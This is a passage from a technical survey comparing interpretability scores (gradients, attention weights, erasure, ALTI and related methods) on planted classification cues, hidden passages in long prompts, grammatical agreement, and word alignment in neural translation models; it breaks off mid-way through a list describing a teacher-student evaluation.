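The fourth step shows that the first model's accuracy could only have come from the cue. Models trained on mixed data averaged more than 99.9 percent accuracy on the cue test sets, while models trained on the original data got 50 percent. Accuracy on ordinary texts fell by at most 0.6 points. In about half of the test texts, the review supported the same label as the cue and could have contributed to the prediction. Bastings and colleagues therefore repeated the test using only texts in which the cue contradicted the original label, and got very similar results.

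### Which scores find the planted tokens

They used short film reviews, long film reviews and Wikipedia comments labelled as toxic or harmless, with three types of cue:

- Single token: "#0" means one class and "#1" the other.
- Token in context: "#0" and "#1" determine the label only if a third special token is also present.
- Ordered pair: both tokens appear, and whichever comes first determines the label.

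Precision is the share of the cue's tokens that a method ranks in the top one for the first type and the top two for the others. The table gives averages over the three datasets. Integrated gradients used a mask baseline in BERT and an unknown-word baseline in the recurrent model.

| Method | BERT: single | BERT: context | BERT: ordered | Recurrent: single | Recurrent: context | Recurrent: ordered |
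|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient length | 0.99 | 0.95 | 0.99 | 0.77 | 0.51 | 0.53 |
| Gradient times input | 0.43 | 0.45 | 0.43 | 1.00 | 0.60 | 0.87 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.80 | 0.57 | 0.60 | 1.00 | 0.76 | 0.76 |
| LIME (random masking) | 0.99 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 1.00 | 0.78 | 0.77 |

In BERT, the length of the gradient finds nearly every planted token. Gradient times input misses more than half of them, but it does better than gradient length in the recurrent model. Bastings and colleagues suspect that BERT's residual connections make its gradients less noisy. Gradient length has no sign, which doesn't matter for finding a planted token but would make it do badly in a test like that of Liu and colleagues.

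Small choices within a method mattered as much as the choice of method. Averaging the coordinates of BERT's gradient instead of taking its length let positive and negative values cancel, which lowered precision to between 0.34 and 0.46. For single tokens in long reviews, integrated gradients had a precision of 0.99 with a mask baseline, 0.59 with zeros and 0.28 with padding.

A precision near 0.5 on a two-token cue often means that the method found one token and missed the other. For the recurrent model on the Wikipedia comments, it took the top 13 tokens of the gradient-length ranking, on average, to cover both tokens of an ordered pair. Ranking one token low may not always be an error, because the checks show that the model needs the combination, not that both tokens matter equally in every text.

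### Attention to planted articles

Zhou and colleagues scored attention, which Bastings and colleagues did not, using a recurrent classifier with one attention layer. They took 12,000 beer reviews, assigned labels at random, and changed every "a", "an" and "the" to "the" in positive reviews and to "a" in negative ones. The classifier got more than 97 percent right, which it could do only by using the articles. Articles made up 7.9 percent of the words and received 8.6 percent of the attention. Their average share of attention over 11 training runs was 10.3 percent.

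In a harder version, only the articles in one half of each review predicted the label. When the predictive articles were in the first half, they received 15.9 percent of the attention on average, with a standard deviation of 25.7 points. One model attended almost exclusively to them, but did not do so again when the researchers retrained it. When the predictive articles were in the second half, they received 12.0 percent, about the same as the other articles. All of these models were more than 97 percent accurate, so similarly accurate models can produce very different heat maps.

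This is strong evidence against reading such weights word by word. It does not show that the attention layer ignored the information, because the recurrent layer can copy an article's identity into neighbouring positions before the attention layer reads them, as it did with pronouns in Pruthi and colleagues' experiments. Each review also repeated the same article many times, so the model did not have to attend to every occurrence. Zhou and colleagues did not compute gradients for these classifiers, so the experiment does not rank attention against other scores.

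### A passage hidden in a long text

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *The Fragile Truth of Saliency*, moved the idea to language models and long prompts. They hid a sentence giving a password inside irrelevant text and ended the prompt with a question about it. The password and the place it opened were invented words, so the model could not know the answer from training. After checking that the model answered correctly, they scored every input token for its importance to the answer and computed a hit ratio:

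```
hit ratio = (scores of system prompt + hidden sentence + question) / all scores
```

The system prompt is the general instruction at the start. The table shows results for Mistral-7B-Instruct, averaged over different positions of the hidden sentence.

| Method | How it scores a token | 1,000 tokens | 3,000 | 5,000 | 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal scores | Same score for every token | 7.2% | 2.4% | 1.4% | 0.7% |
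| Gradient length | Size of the derivative | 10.2% | 3.2% | 2.4% | 1.2% |
| Gradient times input | Derivative times embedding | 13.6% | 3.3% | 2.3% | 1.8% |
| TDD | Internal vectors converted to vocabulary scores | 13.3% | 9.2% | 5.5% | 4.4% |
| TokenSHAP | Shapley values estimated from random sets of tokens | 15.5% | 10.3% | 6.4% | 3.7% |
| AtMan | Effect of altering attention to the token | 20.2% | 13.3% | 7.2% | 3.1% |
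| AT2 | Attention weights, with each head weighted by what ablations show | 20.4% | 14.4% | 10.0% | 5.6% |
| ABO | Learned boost to attention that favours the answer | 45.3% | 27.8% | 18.9% | 15.4% |

The methods that use attention do better than the gradient scores at every length, but none of them scores tokens by raw attention. AT2 learns from ablations which heads to use, AtMan changes attention and runs the model again, and ABO, which Zhang and colleagues propose, searches for the smallest boosts that make the answer more probable. Zhang and colleagues also tested rollout on Llama 2. Rollout and the six other existing methods gave more than half of their total score to irrelevant tokens there, even in the shortest texts.

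Zhang and colleagues conclude that existing methods break down as the text gets longer, but measured by score per token, AT2 separates relevant from irrelevant tokens better in the longer text. It gives each relevant token on average 3.3 times as much as each irrelevant one at 1,000 tokens, and 8.2 times as much at 10,000. For gradient length the ratio barely changes, from 1.5 to 1.6. The share of AT2's score on irrelevant tokens does grow, from 80 to 94 percent, because the number of irrelevant tokens rises from 928 to 9,928 and their tiny scores add up, while the relevant part stays at about 72 tokens.

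Another of their experiments suggests that the rankings remain useful. They removed the lowest-scoring 90 percent of tokens from long question-answering prompts and measured how often Qwen3-14B still answered correctly. Accuracy was 56 percent with AT2's ranking, 41 percent with gradient length and 65 percent with ABO, compared with 4 percent when all tokens had equal scores.

The hit ratio can also be misleadingly high. A score that put all its weight on the first token would get 100 percent, because that token belongs to the system prompt. Attention sinks often occur at that token, so a high hit ratio for raw attention would not show that the weight was on the password. ABO's penalty on boosts pushes most scores towards zero, which can raise its hit ratio without improving the ranking.

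### Words that grammar makes necessary

In "The pictures of Martha do not disgust Anne", the verb has to be "do" because "pictures" is plural. *Quantifying Context Mixing in Transformers* uses such sentences to compare attention-based scores. The experimenters hid the word that had to agree and measured how strongly each score linked the hidden position to the cue, which is "pictures" in this example. BERT restored the hidden word correctly 96 percent of the time. Raw attention did worse than random scores. Norm-weighted attention did much better, and value zeroing, the paper's own method, did best in every layer.

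*Explaining How Transformers Use Context to Build Predictions* (Ferrando, Gállego and colleagues, 2023) also accounts for which answer a contribution favours. For each position, its Logit score sums, over attention layers, how much that position's contribution adds to the logit difference between the grammatical word and an ungrammatical one. In the earlier three-token example, this score equals each token's actual effect on the logit difference.

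A second version, ALTI-Logit, uses ALTI to trace the credit from each position back to the input tokens mixed into it. Suppose two positions add 10 and 4 to a logit, and a word makes up half of the vector at the first position and a quarter of the vector at the second. The word then gets a credit of 10 · 0.5 + 4 · 0.25 = 6.

They compared these scores with gradients and erasure using the mean reciprocal rank. A method gets 1 if it ranks the required word first, 1/2 if second and 1/3 if third, and the table averages this over sentences. Each cell gives the result for GPT-2 Small (124 million parameters) and then GPT-2 XL (1.5 billion). Distance is the average number of tokens back to the required word.

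| Task | Distance | ALTI-Logit | Logit | Gradient length | Gradient times input | Erasure | Random |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noun after "this" or "these" | 1 | 0.65 / 0.54 | 0.74 / 0.66 | 0.36 / 0.26 | 0.39 / 0.49 | 0.35 / 0.33 | 0.46 / 0.47 |
| "Herself" or "himself" | 3.2 | 0.96 / 0.97 | 0.83 / 0.79 | 0.79 / 0.78 | 0.79 / 0.71 | 0.96 / 0.97 | 0.70 / 0.68 |
| Verb agreeing with subject | 3.9 | 0.95 / 0.95 | 0.80 / 0.87 | 0.62 / 0.69 | 0.36 / 0.48 | 0.56 / 0.58 | 0.49 / 0.51 |
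| Verb agreeing with subject | 8 | 0.64 / 0.64 | 0.56 / 0.56 | 0.43 / 0.47 | 0.30 / 0.37 | 0.39 / 0.42 | 0.33 / 0.35 |
| Verb agreeing with subject | 16.4 | 0.57 / 0.63 | 0.45 / 0.42 | 0.43 / 0.49 | 0.22 / 0.26 | 0.37 / 0.41 | 0.25 / 0.23 |
| Name of the recipient | 14.9 | 1.00 / 1.00 | 1.00 / 1.00 | 0.86 / 0.83 | 0.11 / 0.13 | 0.87 / 0.64 | 0.25 / 0.24 |

In the last task, the model has to complete a sentence such as "After Lee and Evelyn went to the lake, Lee gave a grape to" with "Evelyn". ALTI-Logit and Logit score perfectly, while gradient times input does worse than random.

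ALTI-Logit leads most clearly on subject-verb agreement, where it beats every other method at all distances and in both models. Its scores are lower when the subject is distant, but so are random scores, because longer sentences contain more wrong words to pick. The ranking of the methods changes little with model size.

ALTI-Logit does worse than plain Logit when the required word comes immediately before the prediction. The position making the prediction already holds that word, so the MLPs can produce the right form without attention to other positions, and neither score credits tokens for what the MLPs add. Ferrando and colleagues found an MLP unit that favours singular nouns after "this" or "that". Gradient length beats both scores on passives such as "Gerald is hated by the teachers", at 0.75 compared with 0.50 for ALTI-Logit in GPT-2 Small. The comparison shows that vectors from the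 attention layers can be used to identify the required word when a score accounts for their effect on the answer. It doesn't show that the attention weights alone are enough, because it leaves out raw attention, norm-weighted attention and rollout.

### Object outlines in pictures

Vision transformers treat patches of a picture as tokens, and experimenters often use human outlines of objects as the reference answer. Chefer and colleagues tested their method this way on part of ImageNet, a large collection of labelled pictures. Barkan and colleagues later used 4,276 outlined ImageNet pictures. On these, the 2020 method from Chefer's group classified 79.7 percent of pixels correctly as object or background, and the group's 2021 method classified 76.3 percent correctly. The 2021 method did better on a test of how far the model's confidence dropped, with a drop of 37.8 percent compared with 54.0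 percent, where lower is better. Barkan and colleagues caution that a closer match to the outlines need not mean a better explanation. A model may recognise a boat by the water around it, and a faithful map would then extend beyond the boat. Rollout ignores which class scores highest, as *Architecture-Aware Explanation Auditing for Industrial Visual Inspection* (2026) also points out. In a picture with one object, it can therefore match the outline without explaining the choice of class.

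### Did the model use the expected cue?

Planted cues are usually simpler than natural evidence. A made-up token has one meaning and always settles the label, whereas "not" in a film review can support either label. *AttributionLab* (2023) concedes that synthetic settings may look primitive next to real data but defends them as a controlled laboratory, and the same defence applies to transformers with built-in circuits. The defence is stronger for failures than for successes, because a score that misses a cue the model certainly uses is faulty, but one that finds "#0" may still miss irony. Even a slightly harder cue can change the result. In the recurrent model, gradient times input had a precision of 1.00 for single tokens in long reviews and 0.35 when the token depended on context. Zhou and colleagues therefore recommend that developers first train a model that must use a known cue resembling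 the one they are worried about, and check that their method finds it.

As with human word alignments, the model in a grammar test may rely on a different word from the one the rule identifies. Ferrando and colleagues dropped two sets of sentences for this reason. In "Many people have", for example, either "many" or "people" shows that the verb must be plural. Even a sentence with one official cue can contain others. If we delete "these" from "Eva has scared these", the remaining words still require "children" rather than "child", because a singular noun would need an article. Erasure may then give "these" a low score, which would correctly reflect that the model still prefers "children" without it. Erasure's poor result in the first row of the table may therefore be due more to the reference answer than to the method.

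Amirzadeh, Alishahi and Mohebbi (2024), in *How Language Models Prioritize Contextual Grammatical Cues?*, tested which gender cues BERT and GPT-2 use to predict a pronoun. They used biographies containing two to six words that each reveal the person's gender, and had the models predict the last pronoun. For each cue, they replaced its value vector with the one from a version of the text about a person of the opposite gender, then measured how much the probability of the correct pronoun fell. BERT relied most on the first cue and GPT-2 on the last, although any one cue would have been enough to determine the pronoun. A test that accepted only the subject as the correct cue would therefore have marked an accurate explanation of GPT-2 as wrong.

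Value zeroing and norm-weighted attention showed the same preferences as this patching test, while raw attention and rollout showed no clear pattern. This result supports the ranking from the single-cue sentences, this time using a reference answer taken from the model's own behaviour. It covers only two small models and one kind of word.

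## Attention and gradients scored on word alignment

Grammar identifies a required word only in certain constructions, but human word alignments, which link the words of a translation to their source words, provide a reference answer for most words of a sentence. *Word Alignment in the Era of Deep Learning* (Li, 2022) recounts that older statistical translation systems needed these links, and that researchers wrote programs to infer them from large collections of translated sentences. The experiments below use two of these programs, GIZA++ and fast_align, for comparison. Neural translation models learn without any links, so researchers can check whether attention weights, gradients or erasure recover them from a trained model.

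### From scores to links

Zenkel, Wuebker and DeNero (2019), in *Adding Interpretable Attention to Neural Translation Models Improves Word Alignment*, give this example:

```
German:   Wir glauben nicht, daß wir nur Rosinen herauspicken sollten.
English:  We do not believe that we should cherry-pick.
```

"Glauben" corresponds to "believe" and "sollten" to "should". "Rosinen herauspicken", literally "pick out raisins", corresponds as a whole to "cherry-pick". "Nur", meaning "only", has no counterpart in the English.

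A translation transformer has an encoder, which turns each source token into a vector, and a decoder, which generates the translation from left to right. In each decoder layer, some heads attend to the tokens generated so far, and others attend to the encoder's vectors, which is called cross-attention. The cross-attention weights form a table with a row for each token of the translation and a column for each source token.

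Attention weights are graded scores. At the step where the correct next word is "should", a layer might give 0.6 to "sollten", 0.3 to the full stop and the rest to other words. Human annotators either link two words or don't, so experimenters usually link each token of the translation to the source token with the highest score. They do the same with gradients and erasure effects.

Most of these models split rare words into pieces, and experimenters combine the pieces in different ways. Zenkel and colleagues link two words if any of their pieces link. Kobayashi and colleagues sum the scores over a source word's pieces and average them over a translated word's pieces. Many experimenters also train a second model to translate in the opposite direction and merge the two sets of links, which usually reduces errors. A merged result doesn't describe either model alone, so the figures below come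 from single models translating German into English unless otherwise noted.

### Alignment error rate

Annotators often distinguish sure links from merely possible ones. The alignment error rate (AER) uses both kinds:

```
AER = 1 − ( |A ∩ S| + |A ∩ P| ) / ( |A| + |S| )
```

A is the set of predicted links, S the sure links and P the possible links, which include the sure ones. Suppose annotators marked 6 possible links, 4 of them sure. A method predicts 5 links, of which 4 are possible, including 3 sure ones, and 1 is wrong:

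```
AER = 1 − (3 + 4) / (5 + 4) = 0.22
```

Most papers multiply the result by 100, which gives 22. Lower is better.

Without the wrong link, the AER would be 1 − 7/8, or 0.125. If the method also left out its one correct but unsure link, the AER would rise only to 0.14. The measure therefore favours methods that leave out doubtful links, and a method that links every word of the translation makes an error whenever a word has no counterpart. Zenkel and colleagues think this helps explain why GIZA++ does so well on the English-French test set, where 13,400 of the 17,438 links are unsure. GIZA++ predicted 20,200 links, while their own method predicted 26,430. Comparisons between attention and gradients are fairer in this respect because experimenters usually apply the same linking rule to both.

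### Early results

Ghader and Monz (2017), in *What does Attention in Neural Machine Translation Pay Attention to?*, tested two recurrent translation models on 508 hand-aligned sentence pairs. The model that passed each attention result on to the next step had an alignment error rate of 37, compared with 60 for the model that did not and 31 for GIZA++. On average, 54 percent of the attention went to the words that people had linked. The share was 68 percent when the model was producing a noun and 49 percent when it was producing a verb.

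Transformers did worse, with an AER of 66.5 when Zenkel and colleagues averaged the cross-attention weights over all heads and layers. In their example sentence, most of the weight went to the final full stop.

Li, Li and colleagues (2019), in *On the Word Alignment from Neural Machine Translation*, compared attention with a form of erasure. They replaced one source word's embedding with zeros and measured how far the probability of each translated word fell. In a six-layer transformer, erasure had an alignment error rate (AER, lower is better) of 42.8, compared with 54.0 for attention in the best layer and 26.6 for fast_align. Linking words by how often they occur together in translated sentence pairs gave 53.0, so attention was no better than co-occurrence counts even in its best layer. Attention did better on Chinese-English, where its best layer scored 45.2, compared with 65.7 for the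 counts and 41.8 for erasure.

### Gradients with and without smoothing

Ding and colleagues trained more kinds of model: transformers, recurrent models and convolutional models, which combine neighbouring words through filters that slide along the sentence. All three use attention between the translation and the source. The researchers tested them on translation in both directions between English and German (508 hand-aligned sentence pairs), French (447) and Romanian (248).

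The human-annotated links are for existing human translations, which a model would rarely reproduce word for word. Ding and colleagues therefore used forced decoding. They fed the human translation into the decoder one word at a time and scored the source words for each next word in that translation, even when the model would have chosen a different word.

The signed gradient score is the gradient of the translated word's probability with respect to the input, multiplied by the input. The unsigned score, from older work, is the average absolute value of the derivatives. Both were smoothed with SmoothGrad, using 30 noisy copies of the input. The attention weights came from the transformer's final layer, averaged over heads. As a control, they were also averaged over noisy copies of the input.

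| Score | Convolutional | Recurrent | Transformer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention | 38.5 | 42.8 | 53.4 |
| Attention, smoothed | 40.2 | 47.3 | 55.8 |
| Unsigned gradient | 39.0 | 41.0 | 51.1 |
| Unsigned gradient, smoothed | 40.7 | 39.4 | 36.4 |
| Signed gradient | 33.1 | 47.5 | 77.7 |
| Signed gradient, smoothed | 27.3 | 31.4 | 36.4 |

In the transformer, the plain signed gradient was far worse than attention, with an AER of 77.7 compared with 53.4. Smoothing cut its AER to 36.4. Smoothing also made the signed gradient better than attention in the recurrent model, where the plain version had been worse. An experimenter who tried only the plain gradient would have concluded that attention was better in both models.

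Ding and colleagues attribute this to how irregularly a transformer's output responds to its input. When the slope is quite different a short distance away, an average over nearby points reflects a word's overall effect better than a single derivative does. In one example sentence, the plain gradient gave "wir" a very low score for "we", and smoothing made it the top-ranked word. With too little noise, the derivatives came from almost the same point, and with too much, the links became nearly random. Averaging alone does not explain the gain, since averaging attention raised its AER in all three models.

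The researchers chose the noise level using the transformer and 30 sentences from the German-English test set, so the 36.4 makes the smoothed signed gradient look slightly better than it is. But they used the same noise level for every other model and language, and the method beat attention in all 18 combinations of model and translation direction, by 2.6 to 22.8 points.

### Why the sign helped in some models

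Annotators link only words that translate each other. A source word should normally make its translation more probable, which gives it a positive score. Suppose "nur" has a signed score of −0.5 for "should", and "sollten" has 0.3. The linking rule matches "should" with "sollten" if it uses the signs, but with "nur" if it ignores them. Ding and colleagues found an error of this kind in the convolutional model. The unsigned score linked "nur" strongly to "should", although the reference translation left "nur" out and the signed score was strongly negative.

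In that model, the smoothed unsigned gradient had an AER of 40.7, worse than attention, while the signed version had 27.3. The sign can't fully explain this gap, though, because in the transformer both versions scored 36.4 on German to English, and the unsigned one did slightly better on English to French, with 27.0 compared with 29.7. The two versions also differ in that only the signed one multiplies the derivatives by the word's embedding.

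A poor AER also does not show that the unsigned gradient was wrong about the model. If "nur" made "should" much less probable, the prediction did depend on "nur", but the human alignment cannot record that kind of dependence.

### Forced and free decoding

Forced decoding can require explaining a word to which the model gave a very low probability. Li and colleagues found that the AER of erasure generally fell as the model's probability for the reference word rose. In free decoding, the alternative, the model generates its own translation and the experimenter scores the source words for the words it produced.

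Translations produced by free decoding have no existing human word alignments, so Ding and colleagues ran fast_align on them in both directions. They treated links found in both directions as sure and the rest as possible. The table compares the two settings.

| Model | Attention, forced | Attention, free | Smoothed signed gradient, forced | Smoothed signed gradient, free |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Convolutional | 38.5 | 27.4 | 27.3 | 13.7 |
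| Recurrent | 42.8 | 33.6 | 31.4 | 20.5 |
| Transformer | 53.4 | 50.2 | 36.4 | 26.6 |

The smoothed signed gradient again beat attention in all 18 combinations. The lower error rates are harder to interpret, because they measure agreement with fast_align, which makes many errors itself: its AER was 28.4 on the hand-aligned German-English sentences. The models' translations were also often more literal than the human ones, which makes them easier to align.

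Li and colleagues annotated by hand their transformer's free English translations of 200 Chinese sentences. On these, erasure had an AER of 20.4, compared with 25.2 for fast_align. With forced decoding on the full test set, fast_align did better, with 36.6 compared with 41.8 for erasure. Only the rankings can be compared, because the two pairs of figures come from different translations, but the reversal suggests that forced decoding can make a method look worse than it does on the model's own output. Li and colleagues did not score attention on the 200 translations.

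### The word going in and the word coming out

A decoder takes in the word it has just written and predicts the next one. When translating "ein Schüler" as "a student", for example, it takes in "a" and should then predict "student". At that step, a large attention weight on "Schüler" corresponds to the output word, while a large weight on "ein" corresponds to the input word. Kobayashi and colleagues found both patterns in a six-layer transformer. Earlier layers tended to attend to the source word for the decoder's input, and later layers to the source word for its output.

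All the attention results so far treat the weights as alignments for the output word. This puts attention at a disadvantage, because its weights are the same whichever word comes next, while gradient and erasure scores depend on the word being explained. Ding and colleagues also mention earlier evidence that alignments from attention can be off by one position, which could happen when weights that fit the input word are assigned to the output word.

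Kobayashi and colleagues therefore scored both readings with forced decoding and averaged the results over five training runs. The layer mean is the average of the six layers' error rates.

| Score | Output word, layer mean | Output word, best layer | Input word, layer mean | Input word, best layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attention weights | 68.4 | 47.7 | 68.5 | 29.8 |
| Norm-weighted attention | 62.9 | 41.4 | 60.4 | 25.0 |

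For comparison, fast_align scored 28.4 and GIZA++ 21.0. Norm-weighted attention was better than the weights alone throughout, partly because the weights often peaked at the end-of-sentence token, whose vector is short. But in the best layer, switching from the output word to the input word made a much larger difference, lowering the AER by 17.9 points for the weights and 16.4 for the norms. Switching from weights to norms lowered it by 6.3 points with the output word and 4.8 with the input word.

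Norms also did better than weights in a version with eight heads per layer instead of four. For the input word, the best layer scored 38.7 with weights and 26.3 with norms. Scores from weights varied much more between training runs, with a standard deviation of 8.9 points compared with 1.9 for norms, so a single run could greatly exaggerate or hide the difference.

Norm-weighted attention scored 25.0 and Ding and colleagues' smoothed gradients scored 36.4 (lower is better), but the first score is for the decoder's input word and the second is for its output word. After "student" has gone into the decoder, attention to "Schüler" can help predict the next word. It cannot explain why the model wrote "student", because the model had already chosen that word. Input-word alignment shows that the decoder tracks where its last word came from. On the output word, norm-weighted attention scored 41.4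 in its best layer, worse than the gradients.

### How much the layer matters

In *Accurate Word Alignment Induction from Neural Machine Translation*, Chen, Liu and colleagues (2020) studied the same two readings in a six-layer transformer with about 37 million parameters. They reported much lower error rates for attention, even for the output word. The table lists results for raw attention in transformers, all with forced decoding from German to English.

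| Experiment | Layers used | Word linked | AER |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zenkel and colleagues | All, weights averaged | Output | 66.5 |
| Li and colleagues | Best of six | Output | 54.0 |
| Ding and colleagues | Final | Output | 53.4 |
| Kobayashi and colleagues | Best of six | Output | 47.7 |
| Chen and colleagues | All, weights averaged | Output | 40.9 |
| Chen and colleagues | Second-to-last | Output | 33.3 |
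| Kobayashi and colleagues | Best of six | Input | 29.8 |
| Chen and colleagues | Third | Input | 20.9 |

Attention is 17 points worse than the smoothed gradient, which scores 36.4, if we use the final layer from Ding and colleagues, but 3 points better if we use the second-to-last layer from Chen and colleagues. In Chen and colleagues' comparison, that layer did better than the smoothed signed gradient in five of six translation directions and better than erasure in all six. But their gradient figures are identical to those of Ding and colleagues, so the attention and gradient scores probably come from separately trained models. This matters because results for similar models differ widely. The best layer in Kobayashi and colleagues' model was 14 points worse for the output word than Chen and colleagues' second-to-last layer, perhaps partly because of how the experimenters treated word pieces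 and the end-of-sentence token.

The final layer may have been a poor choice. Chen and colleagues found that one model's final layer became worse at aligning the output word late in training, while its fifth layer remained good at it. They suspect that the final layer attends to other information once the fifth has identified the right source word. The claim that gradients beat attention in transformers therefore depends partly on comparison with a weak baseline. The claim is better supported for the recurrent and convolutional models, where this objection does not apply.

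Averaging the layers does not solve the problem, because different layers align different words. In Chen and colleagues' tests, the first three layers had error rates of 31.5, 22.7 and 20.9 for the input word, and the last three had 55.7, 80.5 and 81.5. Averaging the weights of all six layers gave an error rate of 54.7, far worse than any of the first three.

### Choosing a layer without the answers

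Chen and colleagues note that earlier researchers chose the second-to-last layer as the best by computing the AER of every layer on the test set. This probably inflates the result only slightly, because there were only six layers to choose from and hundreds of sentences to test them on. The larger problem is that someone who wants to interpret attention on a new text has no human-annotated word links to choose a layer with.

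Chen and colleagues devised a rule for choosing a layer without hand-labelled alignments. They trained one model in each translation direction, extracted links from every layer of both, and chose the pair of layers whose links agreed best on separate sentences. For the input word, this gave the third layer in both models, which was also the best layer on the test set. Kobayashi and colleagues instead chose the layer whose contributions had the greatest average length. This gave the best layer for the input word, with an alignment error rate (AER) of 25.0, but for the output word it gave a layer with an AER of 83.0, twice that of the best layer.

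The layer with the lowest AER is the most plausible because its links most resemble those of human annotators, but the prediction may have depended more on information from another layer. Tuning a gradient's noise level on human links raises the same problem. Ding and colleagues advise against using word alignment as a benchmark for gradient scores because the links are ambiguous. They suggest tasks with a clear right answer, such as subject-verb agreement.

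## What alignment errors reveal about a translation model

After writing "ladies and", a model translating from German hardly needs the source sentence to continue with "gentlemen". Annotators still link "gentlemen" to a German word, so attention to anything else counts as an alignment error. Ferrando and Costa-jussà (2021), in *Attention Weights in Transformer NMT Fail Aligning Words Between Sequences*, argue that many alignment errors arise this way, and that the errors can be used to identify when a model relies on the words it has already written rather than on the source.

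### Attention to the end of the sentence

Ferrando and Costa-jussà trained a six-layer transformer to translate German into English and scored its cross-attention on the same 508 hand-aligned sentence pairs as the earlier experiments. They sorted the wrong links in the best layer into five categories. Three of these are links to the final punctuation mark or to the end-of-sentence token, which closes every source sentence. The links came from ordinary words, words with no direct translation and the last pieces of split words. These three categories made up 60.6 percent of the errors for the decoder's output word and 38.7 percent for its input word.

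The end-of-sentence token contributes almost nothing to a head's output, even when a high attention weight makes it look wrongly aligned with a word. Its value vector had nearly zero length in every head, except in one of five training runs, where the final full stop had the near-zero vector instead. A head's weights must add up to 1, so they can't all be zero, but putting most of the weight on a token with a near-zero value vector has almost the same effect.

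The model adds the output of cross-attention to the decoder's residual stream, which already holds information about the English words so far. Suppose, for illustration, that the residual vector has length 3, and that the transformed value vectors have length 2 for "Kollegen" and 0.05 for the end token. With a weight of 0.9 on "Kollegen", cross-attention adds a vector of length about 1.8. With 0.9 on the end token and 0.1 on "Kollegen", it adds a vector of length only about 0.2, so information about the English words dominates the result.

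To check whether the model relied on the English words in these cases, Ferrando and Costa-jussà added a little random noise to the source embeddings but not the English ones, then did the reverse, and recorded how much the probability of the next word varied each time. They examined in detail a sentence from a speech that opens with "Herr Kommissar, liebe Kolleginnen und Kollegen!" The probability of "gentlemen" depended heavily on the English words before it, and a smoothed gradient pointed to "ladies". Similarly, "by" depended on "begin", and "for" on "thanking". When predicting each of these words, the model put a lot of attention on the final tokens.

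Across the whole test set, prepositions and similar words gave more than half their attention to the final tokens 49.1 percent of the time, compared with 12.4 percent for verbs and 6.8 percent for numbers. The paper concludes that function words are more prone to this, which is only partly right. Determiners such as "the" (9.4 percent) and auxiliary verbs such as "has" (4.5 percent) are also function words, but they did this much less often than nouns (24 percent).

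### Masking the final tokens

If the model attends to the final tokens only to limit the influence of the source, its attention to the other tokens might still identify the right word. Ferrando and Costa-jussà tested this by ignoring the final tokens when they picked the highest weight, without changing the model. The alignment error rate (lower is better) fell from 47.7 to 39.3 for the output word and from 29.8 to 23.5 for the input word.

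The error rate for the output word fell by about 18 percent, which is a clear improvement but smaller than one might expect, given that 60.6 percent of the output-word errors were links to final tokens. One reason is probably that every English word still gets a link, so masking replaces one wrong link with another when a word has no German counterpart.

Ferrando, Gállego and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Opening the Black Box of Neural Machine Translation*, took a more general approach. Their method, ALTI+, extends ALTI to models with an encoder and a decoder, and counts the residual stream as a contributor alongside the source tokens. Let y be the vector that comes out of the cross-attention step, and v_j the part of it that comes from contributor j:

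```
closeness(j) = max(0, ‖y‖ − ‖y − v_j‖)
share(j)     = closeness(j) / sum of all closeness values
```

Length here means the sum of the coordinates' absolute values. Suppose the residual stream supplies (3, 0), "Kollegen" supplies (0, 1) and the end token supplies (0, 0). Then y is (3, 1), with length 4. The closeness values are 3, 1 and 0, so the shares are 0.75, 0.25 and 0. The end token's share is 0 however large its attention weight was. ALTI+ then combines the shares across layers, as rollout does with attention weights, to score every source word and every English word so far.

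The table compares error rates for the output word in similar models, each averaged over five training runs.

| Score | Alignment error rate |
|---|---|
| Attention weights | 47.7 |
| Norm-weighted attention | 41.4 |
| Attention weights, final tokens masked | 39.3 |
| Masked, with heads weighted by gradient size | 38.5 |
| ALTI+, cross-attention shares in the fifth layer | 38.8 |

ALTI+ is no better here than masked attention, given that results varied by about 1.5 points between training runs. Most of its advantage over the plain weights on this test may therefore come from discounting two tokens. Alignment error rate does not measure its other advantage, a score for the English words.

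### Does attention explain the predictions?

Ferrando and Costa-jussà conclude that cross-attention is well suited to interpreting translation models, even though it misaligns words. Ferrando and colleagues added what looks like strong support by finding that attention to the end token correlated closely with the share of the residual stream in almost every layer, especially the last ones. They take this as proof that the model uses the end token to skip the source.

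Much of that correlation follows from the arithmetic. In the example above, suppose the head moves half of its weight on "Kollegen" to the end token. "Kollegen" now supplies (0, 0.5), the closeness values become 3, 0.5 and 0, and the residual stream's share rises from 0.75 to 0.86, even though the residual stream itself hasn't changed. Because the end token's vector is nearly zero, we should expect its weight to rise and fall with the residual share. The correlation confirms how the layer combines its inputs, but it doesn't show that the next word depended on the English words.

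The noise experiment measures dependence, but the noise was only 1 percent of each embedding's length. The method therefore measures roughly the same thing as a plain gradient and can also miss saturated effects. A stronger test would stop the heads from attending to the end token while the model runs and check whether "gentlemen" becomes less likely.

Hallucinations provide better evidence, because the translation is known to have little to do with the source. Ferrando and colleagues produced them by inserting an "unknown" token among the English words. They kept the cases where this lowered the translation's BLEU score from an acceptable 20 or more to 3 or less. BLEU measures, from 0 to 100, how many word sequences a translation shares with a reference. ALTI+ attributed much less of these translations to the source than it did for normal ones. This supports ALTI+, but it is little evidence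 about the attention weights alone, because ALTI+ also uses the vectors and the residual stream.

Even if we accept the account of the end token, a map of cross-attention weights leaves out much of what we need to know. We need the value vectors to tell which token is the empty one, since that differed between training runs. The map has no columns for English words, so it can suggest that "gentlemen" came from the English context but not that it came from "ladies". The encoder has also already mixed the source words. By ALTI's measure, on average only 41 percent of a final encoder vector came from the word at its own position, and about 47 percent in a larger multilingual model.

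Speech models suggest how much this mixing matters. In *Cross-Attention is Half Explanation in Speech-to-Text Models*, Papi, Fucci and colleagues (2025) compared cross-attention with two forms of erasure in models that transcribe English and Italian speech or translate between the two languages. They masked parts of the recording and, separately, set the encoder's output vectors to zero. The second method leaves the mixing inside the encoder out of the comparison. By their estimate, attention captured about 50 percent of the relevance of the input, and at best 52 to 75 percent of the relevance of the encoder's vectors. These percentages are based on Pearson correlations, so they measure how similar the attention and relevance maps are, not how much of a prediction attention explains. Still, attention missed a substantial part of what erasure found, even when mixing in the encoder could not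 be the cause.

### Giving the maps to a student model

Nourbakhsh, Lamsiyah and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Explainable AI Attribution Methods in Neural Machine Translation*, dispense with human alignments. Their idea is that a good map of a model's dependencies should help another model translate. The procedure is as follows:

1. Give a trained translation model, the teacher, a source sentence and its human translation.
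2. Compute a map that scores every source token for every token of the translation.
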